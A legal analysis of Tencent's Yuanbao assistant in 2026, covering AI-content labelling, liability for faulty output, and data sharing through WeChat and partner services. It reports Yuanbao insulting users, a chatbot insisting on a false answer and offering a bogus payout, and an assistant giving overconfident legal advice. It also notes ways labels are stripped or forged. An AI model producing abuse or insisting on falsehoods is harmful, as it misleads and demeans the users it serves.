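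羊城派 gives no failure rate for Yuanbao's labels. Regulators removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts during the campaign, but these totals cover many services and many kinds of illegal content, so they can't be used to calculate Yuanbao's rate. A useful test would be to generate several hundred Yuanbao pictures, measure the visible labels, read the "AIGC" field, and repeat the checks after posting the files on WeChat and other networks.

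The labels have well-known weaknesses. A screenshot produces a new file without the original metadata, and many programs strip metadata when they compress a picture. Anyone can crop out a label in a corner. Unless a provider protects the metadata with something like a cryptographic signature, someone could also forge it to attribute a picture to the wrong company.

The system does not depend on any single mark, which helps with careless users, who are probably the majority. If the metadata disappears, the visible label may survive, and if both go, the user still has to declare the content and the platform still has to look for traces. The ban on removal also lets regulators punish people who strip labels deliberately. These safeguards are much weaker against a fraudster, who will crop the picture, declare nothing and hope that the detection software misses it.

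Enforcement figures show that unlabelled material was still common months after the rules took effect. In February 2026 regulators announced that they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). The violations included invented stories and impersonation of public figures. The figures count only what regulators caught, so they don't measure what share escaped.

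WeChat's software may also mistake human work for AI work. If the novelist paints the lighthouse herself, the platform could still mark her painting as suspected AI content. Article 10 forbids improper labelling that harms other people's rights, but the Labelling Measures contain no separate appeal procedure for her. She would have to complain through WeChat's ordinary channels, and her best evidence would be early sketches or a dated working file.

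## Faulty output, WeChat and third-party services in 2026

Twice in early 2026, Yuanbao generated insults in response to ordinary requests for help. The earlier licence dispute had been about what Tencent could take from its users, whereas these incidents concerned what users can claim when the output is at fault. Later that year, Tencent connected Yuanbao to other companies' services, which raised further questions about who is responsible for mistakes.

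### The insults of January and February

On Friday 2 January, a user of RedNote, a Chinese social network, posted screenshots and a recording of a coding session with Yuanbao. According to The Star's *It's HAL out there*, the user had asked Yuanbao to debug and change some code, without using any banned or sensitive language. The replies included "Get lost" and "Can't you debug it yourself?", and one called a request dumb. Yuanbao produced abusive replies on two occasions within two hours. TechNode reports that the replies also included the word "jerk" and that several users posted screenshots, so the fault may have affected more than one account.

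Tencent apologised under the post the next day, blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output" and promised an internal investigation. Some readers suspected that an irritated employee had typed the replies, but Tencent said its logs showed no human involvement. It had faced the same suspicion in December, when people found Yuanbao's social media replies too personable for a machine. Tencent answered then that the model alone writes every reply marked as AI-generated (Zhitongcaijing, 2026). Whether the model or an employee wrote the replies makes little difference to Tencent's responsibility, since a company also answers for what its employees write at work.

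The second incident took place on 16 February, Lunar New Year's Eve, when a man in Xi'an was making a greeting picture. According to Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026), he gave about five instructions, used no prohibited words, and asked for changes only because he disliked the results. The early versions were poor but harmless. In the last one, Yuanbao replaced his wish for a happy new year and a smooth career with an obscene insult about the recipient's mother. Tencent blamed the model's handling of multi-turn dialogue, in which each request builds on the last. It said it had corrected the fault, and apologised again.

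The term "low-probability" describes how often a fault occurs but doesn't explain its cause. The February explanation is a little more informative, because both incidents involved repeated requests for changes. Tencent published no error rate or technical account, and press reports mention no compensation. Tencent's January promise could still matter in a later lawsuit. After January, the company could hardly argue that abusive output was unforeseeable, though it could say that a fault in text replies gave little warning of one in pictures.

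### What a warning is worth in court

Press coverage of Yuanbao's agreement does not quote its disclaimers. Terms for AI assistants commonly state that output may be wrong and is not professional advice, and that users rely on it at their own risk. The best guide to the value of such clauses in China is a Hangzhou Internet Court judgment on a chatbot from a different, unnamed company. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates the judgment to December 2025.

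*全国首例生成式AI"幻觉"引发侵权之诉* (宋 and 吴, 2026) gives the fullest account. In June 2025, a man named Liang asked the chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it still answered that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he produced the university's own admissions information, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, where he then filed a claim for 9,999 yuan.

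The court held that the promise did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person and can't act as a company's agent, the company had not used the model to announce its own intentions, and Liang had no reasonable ground for relying on a randomly generated offer. It also treated the chatbot as a service, not a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without fault, but under Article 1165 of the Civil Code Liang had to show that the company was at fault. The court then set out three duties of care:

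- **Banned content:** the provider has a strict duty to screen out material that the law prohibits.
- **Warnings:** it must tell users conspicuously that output may be inaccurate, and warn them directly, at the time, in particular situations where major interests are at stake.
- **Reliability:** it must use the industry's usual methods of improving accuracy, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before answering.

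The court found no fault because the company had placed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface, and used retrieval. Liang also had no evidence that he had lost anything or that the false answer had affected his application. Neither side appealed.

The disclaimer helped the company as proof that it had warned Liang, but the court did not treat his acceptance of the agreement as a waiver of his right to sue. A warning that appeared only in the agreement, which few people read, would have been much weaker evidence.

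Xiao Wan, a presiding judge at the court, argued that strict liability could discourage innovation because a chatbot's answers are open-ended and never fully repeatable. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, praised the judgment but said scholars strongly disagree about whether fault or strict liability should apply. There is a good case for strict liability, because under the fault standard a user must prove both fault and actual harm, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, but cannot inspect the model, its logs or the company's tests.

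Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, summarises the courts' approach as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy". She advises providers to keep dated versions of their warnings and terms. Users with a claim would be wise to keep dated copies too.

Providers sometimes lose under a duty-of-care test. EHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) reports that a social media platform sued two companies for unfair competition over an AI tool aimed at the platform. The court found that the companies had breached their duty of care in both how the tool worked and what it was for, and awarded the platform 100,000 yuan. The case helps chatbot users only indirectly, because the claimant was a business whose content ecosystem the tool had damaged.

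### Insults, bad advice and "at your own risk"

A warning that answers may contain mistakes does not cover the insults of early 2026, because an insult is not a factual error and reading the warning does not mean agreeing to be abused.

The claim might even fall under the strictest of the Hangzhou duties, the one on banned content. The CAC's 2020 rules on online content classify insults that violate others' rights as illegal information. Cheng reads the duty as an obligation of result, so the provider is at fault as soon as such content appears. Tencent could reply that the list is meant for attacks on someone in front of other people, and that a stray vulgarity in a private chat is merely undesirable content.

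Harm would be harder to prove. Article 1024 of the Civil Code defines reputation as how other people regard someone, so an insult that only its target has seen does not lower it. Article 990 protects personal dignity more generally, but Article 1183 allows damages for distress only if the mental harm is serious. OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation*, an entry in an incident database, classifies the Xi'an picture as a violation of the man's personality rights, but the entry's text is AI-generated and has no legal force. The most likely remedy is an apology, which Tencent has already given. The man would have had a stronger claim if he had sent the picture to a client before noticing the words.

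Bad professional advice can cost more. In another Xi'an case, reported in 百姓关注's *男子侵权被索赔AI称不调解你稳赢* (2026), the owner of a well-known liquor brand sued a shopkeeper named Zhang for 50,000 yuan after he used its trademark without permission. An unnamed AI assistant assured him that he would pay nothing and was certain to win if he refused mediation. He refused, and read out a defence the assistant had written. The judge found it contradictory and legally wrong, and the court ordered him to stop using the trademark and pay damages.

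Zhang committed the infringement himself, so he could not blame the assistant for it. At most he could claim the difference between the judgment and the settlement he might have reached. But a lawsuit clearly involves a major interest, so a small "AI-generated" label under the reply might not satisfy the second duty set out by the Hangzhou court. A provider in Tencent's position would be safer with a specific warning beside legal, medical and financial answers.

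The Civil Code also limits clauses that put all risk on the user. Article 506 voids any exclusion of liability for personal injury to the other party, or for property loss caused deliberately or through gross negligence. Article 497 voids standard terms that unreasonably reduce the drafter's liability, and Article 496 requires the drafter to point out important terms, including exclusions. A clause telling users to check important answers would probably be valid, but one excluding every claim, including claims for Tencent's own carelessness, probably would not. Neither clause affects Tencent's responsibility to the CAC for generated content.

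### WeChat messages and other people's consent

Under WeChat's notices for its AI features, WeChat provides only the entry point and Yuanbao provides the service. The text of these notices comes from reposts on Sina dated 24 July 2026, not from a Tencent page, and may have changed since. 新闻聚焦速览 reposted the notice on chats, files and articles, and 每日头条纪事 reposted the one on screenshots.

| Feature | What Yuanbao receives | Safeguard in the notice |
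|---|---|---|
| Analyse chat records | The messages a user selects, including pictures, video and documents | Encrypted transfer; WeChat de-identifies nicknames |
| Summarise | A file or a public-account article | Encrypted transfer of files from chats |
| Ask AI about a screenshot | The picture, sent from the user's device | WeChat does not collect, transmit or store it |

Encryption protects the messages in transit, but Yuanbao must read them to summarise them. De-identifying nicknames helps only a little, because people name each other in their messages. The screenshot notice contains no such safeguard, so a screenshot of the same chat may show every nickname and profile photo.

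Suppose a mother in a class group of forty parents selects a day's messages and asks Yuanbao what the children need for a school trip. In one of those messages, another parent names her son and says he has asthma. Under the notice, the first mother agrees to the transfer by tapping the menu. The other thirty-nine parents have not agreed to it and may not know about it.

The Personal Information Protection Law exempts individuals who handle information for personal or family purposes. This probably covers the mother, although the Civil Code's privacy rules still apply to her. Tencent is not exempt, and it cannot rely on its contract with her to process the boy's health information, because that legal basis covers only the parties to a contract. Its best argument is that it acts on her instructions, as a contractor would, and uses the messages only to write her summary. Her duty under the notice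 to protect other people's information does not remove Tencent's duties.

That argument would fail if Tencent also trained on the messages. The notice does not mention the Experience Optimization Plan, but it treats the selected messages as inputs to Yuanbao, and Lv reported that the March 2025 agreement kept uploaded content out of training unless the user turned the plan on. The natural reading is that the mother's setting determines whether Tencent can train on the messages. If the plan is off, Tencent should not train on any of them. Even if it is on, she can license only what she wrote herself, so Tencent would need another basis for using everyone else's words. It is unclear where someone who uses Yuanbao only through WeChat would find the setting.

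The division between entry point and service may also matter less than it appears. Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems operates WeChat in mainland China and probably operates Yuanbao too. If so, a user suing under either set of terms would sue the same company.

### Group spaces and outside bots

Yuanbao has its own group spaces, called 元宝派 or Yuanbao Party. Tencent promoted them in early 2026 with cash giveaways that, as Ma describes, flooded WeChat groups with links. No published report sets out separate terms for these spaces. Under the CAC's rules on internet groups (国家互联网信息办公室), the provider must at least publish its management rules, sign a service agreement with users, verify their identities before they can post, and protect their personal information. The rules also cover a group's founder, managers and members.

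Consent is simpler here than in a WeChat group, because everyone in the space should have accepted Yuanbao's agreement. But if one member has turned on the optimisation plan and another has not, Tencent can fairly train only on the first member's messages. It is unclear from the reported terms whether Tencent can train on a reply that draws on both members' messages.

According to the documentation of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, users can create a bot in Yuanbao's settings and connect it to their own agent, which can then take part in private and group chats. A member's message may end up on another member's computer or with the company that supplies the agent's model. Tencent's promises about training would not bind that other member or the company.

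At a briefing on 1 September 2026, a CAC official warned about agents with system-level permissions, naming OpenClaw as an example, and said that many agents' "skill" plug-ins had confirmed security risks, according to 央视新闻's *中央网信办警示 人工智能领域面临5大安全风险* (2026). The warning did not mention Yuanbao.

### Orders through the open platform

Tencent opened Yuanbao to other companies' services on 30 October 2026. STAR Market Daily's *腾讯元宝开放平台上线，美团、携程等品牌已接入* (2026) lists Meituan, the food-delivery company, and Ctrip, the travel agency, among the first to connect. Others offer fitness, film tickets, recruitment, flat rentals and parcel tracking. A Tencent ride-hailing service was due to follow. The report does not cover liability or data, so both have to be assessed under general law.

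If a user books a hotel through Ctrip's service and the hotel has no room, the user's claim is against Ctrip or the hotel, as it would be in Ctrip's own app. An error by Yuanbao is a more difficult case. If a user asks for a room on 3 May and Yuanbao orders one for 4 May, Ctrip has supplied what was ordered. Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law makes a contract concluded through an automated system binding on the party using that system, and Ctrip would argue that the user is that party. The user could answer that Tencent runs the system, or sue Tencent for carelessness.

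Much would then depend on whether Yuanbao showed the date before payment. Article 50 of the same law requires e-commerce operators to let people correct input errors before they submit an order. If the screen showed 4 May and the user confirmed it, a court would probably hold them to the booking. If Yuanbao completed the order without showing the date, Tencent would find it hard to claim that it had taken reasonable care. Tencent might also have an e-commerce platform's duties if a court found that Yuanbao matches buyers with sellers, but that is untested.

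When a user books through Ctrip in Yuanbao, Tencent can pass Ctrip the name and dates needed for the reservation, but must tell the user who receives them. Tencent would need separate consent to share anything more, such as earlier chats about the user's budget or health. Ctrip's privacy policy governs its copy of the data, and deleting the conversation in Yuanbao would not delete the booking record.

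### The reported agent and the rules on human-like AI

*腾讯Personal Agent产品"元宝助手"曝光* (杨, 2026) reports that Tencent is also developing a personal agent called Yuanbao Assistant, with its own app. Tencent has not announced it. Such an agent remembers a user's preferences and unfinished tasks and keeps working in the background. No report links a change in the user agreement to the agent, the group spaces or the open platform. An agent that acts unprompted would need clearer terms than a chatbot does, especially on which purchases it may make without asking and how the user can cancel them.

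It might also bring Yuanbao under China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, in force since 15 July 2026. The CAC's December 2025 draft covered services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with people. The final Article 2, in the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), covers such services only if the emotional interaction is continuing. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives AI companions and virtual relationships as examples, and places customer-service bots outside the rules.

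That definition does not cover Yuanbao's ordinary work of answering questions and editing files. A friendly tone, like the one that made people suspect a human writer in December, should not change this. The definition would probably cover a character that a user returns to every day for comfort, and it might cover an agent with a long memory and a marked personality. The boundary is uncertain, and *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the Measures for leaving both the central concepts and the regulated parties unclear.

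A service that fell under the Measures would need safety assessments, anti-addiction measures and extra protection for children and elderly users. The Measures could also disrupt the open platform. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that providers of human-like services may not give user interaction data to third parties. A companion that also booked hotels would need to send Ctrip the reservation details without the conversation that led to the booking.
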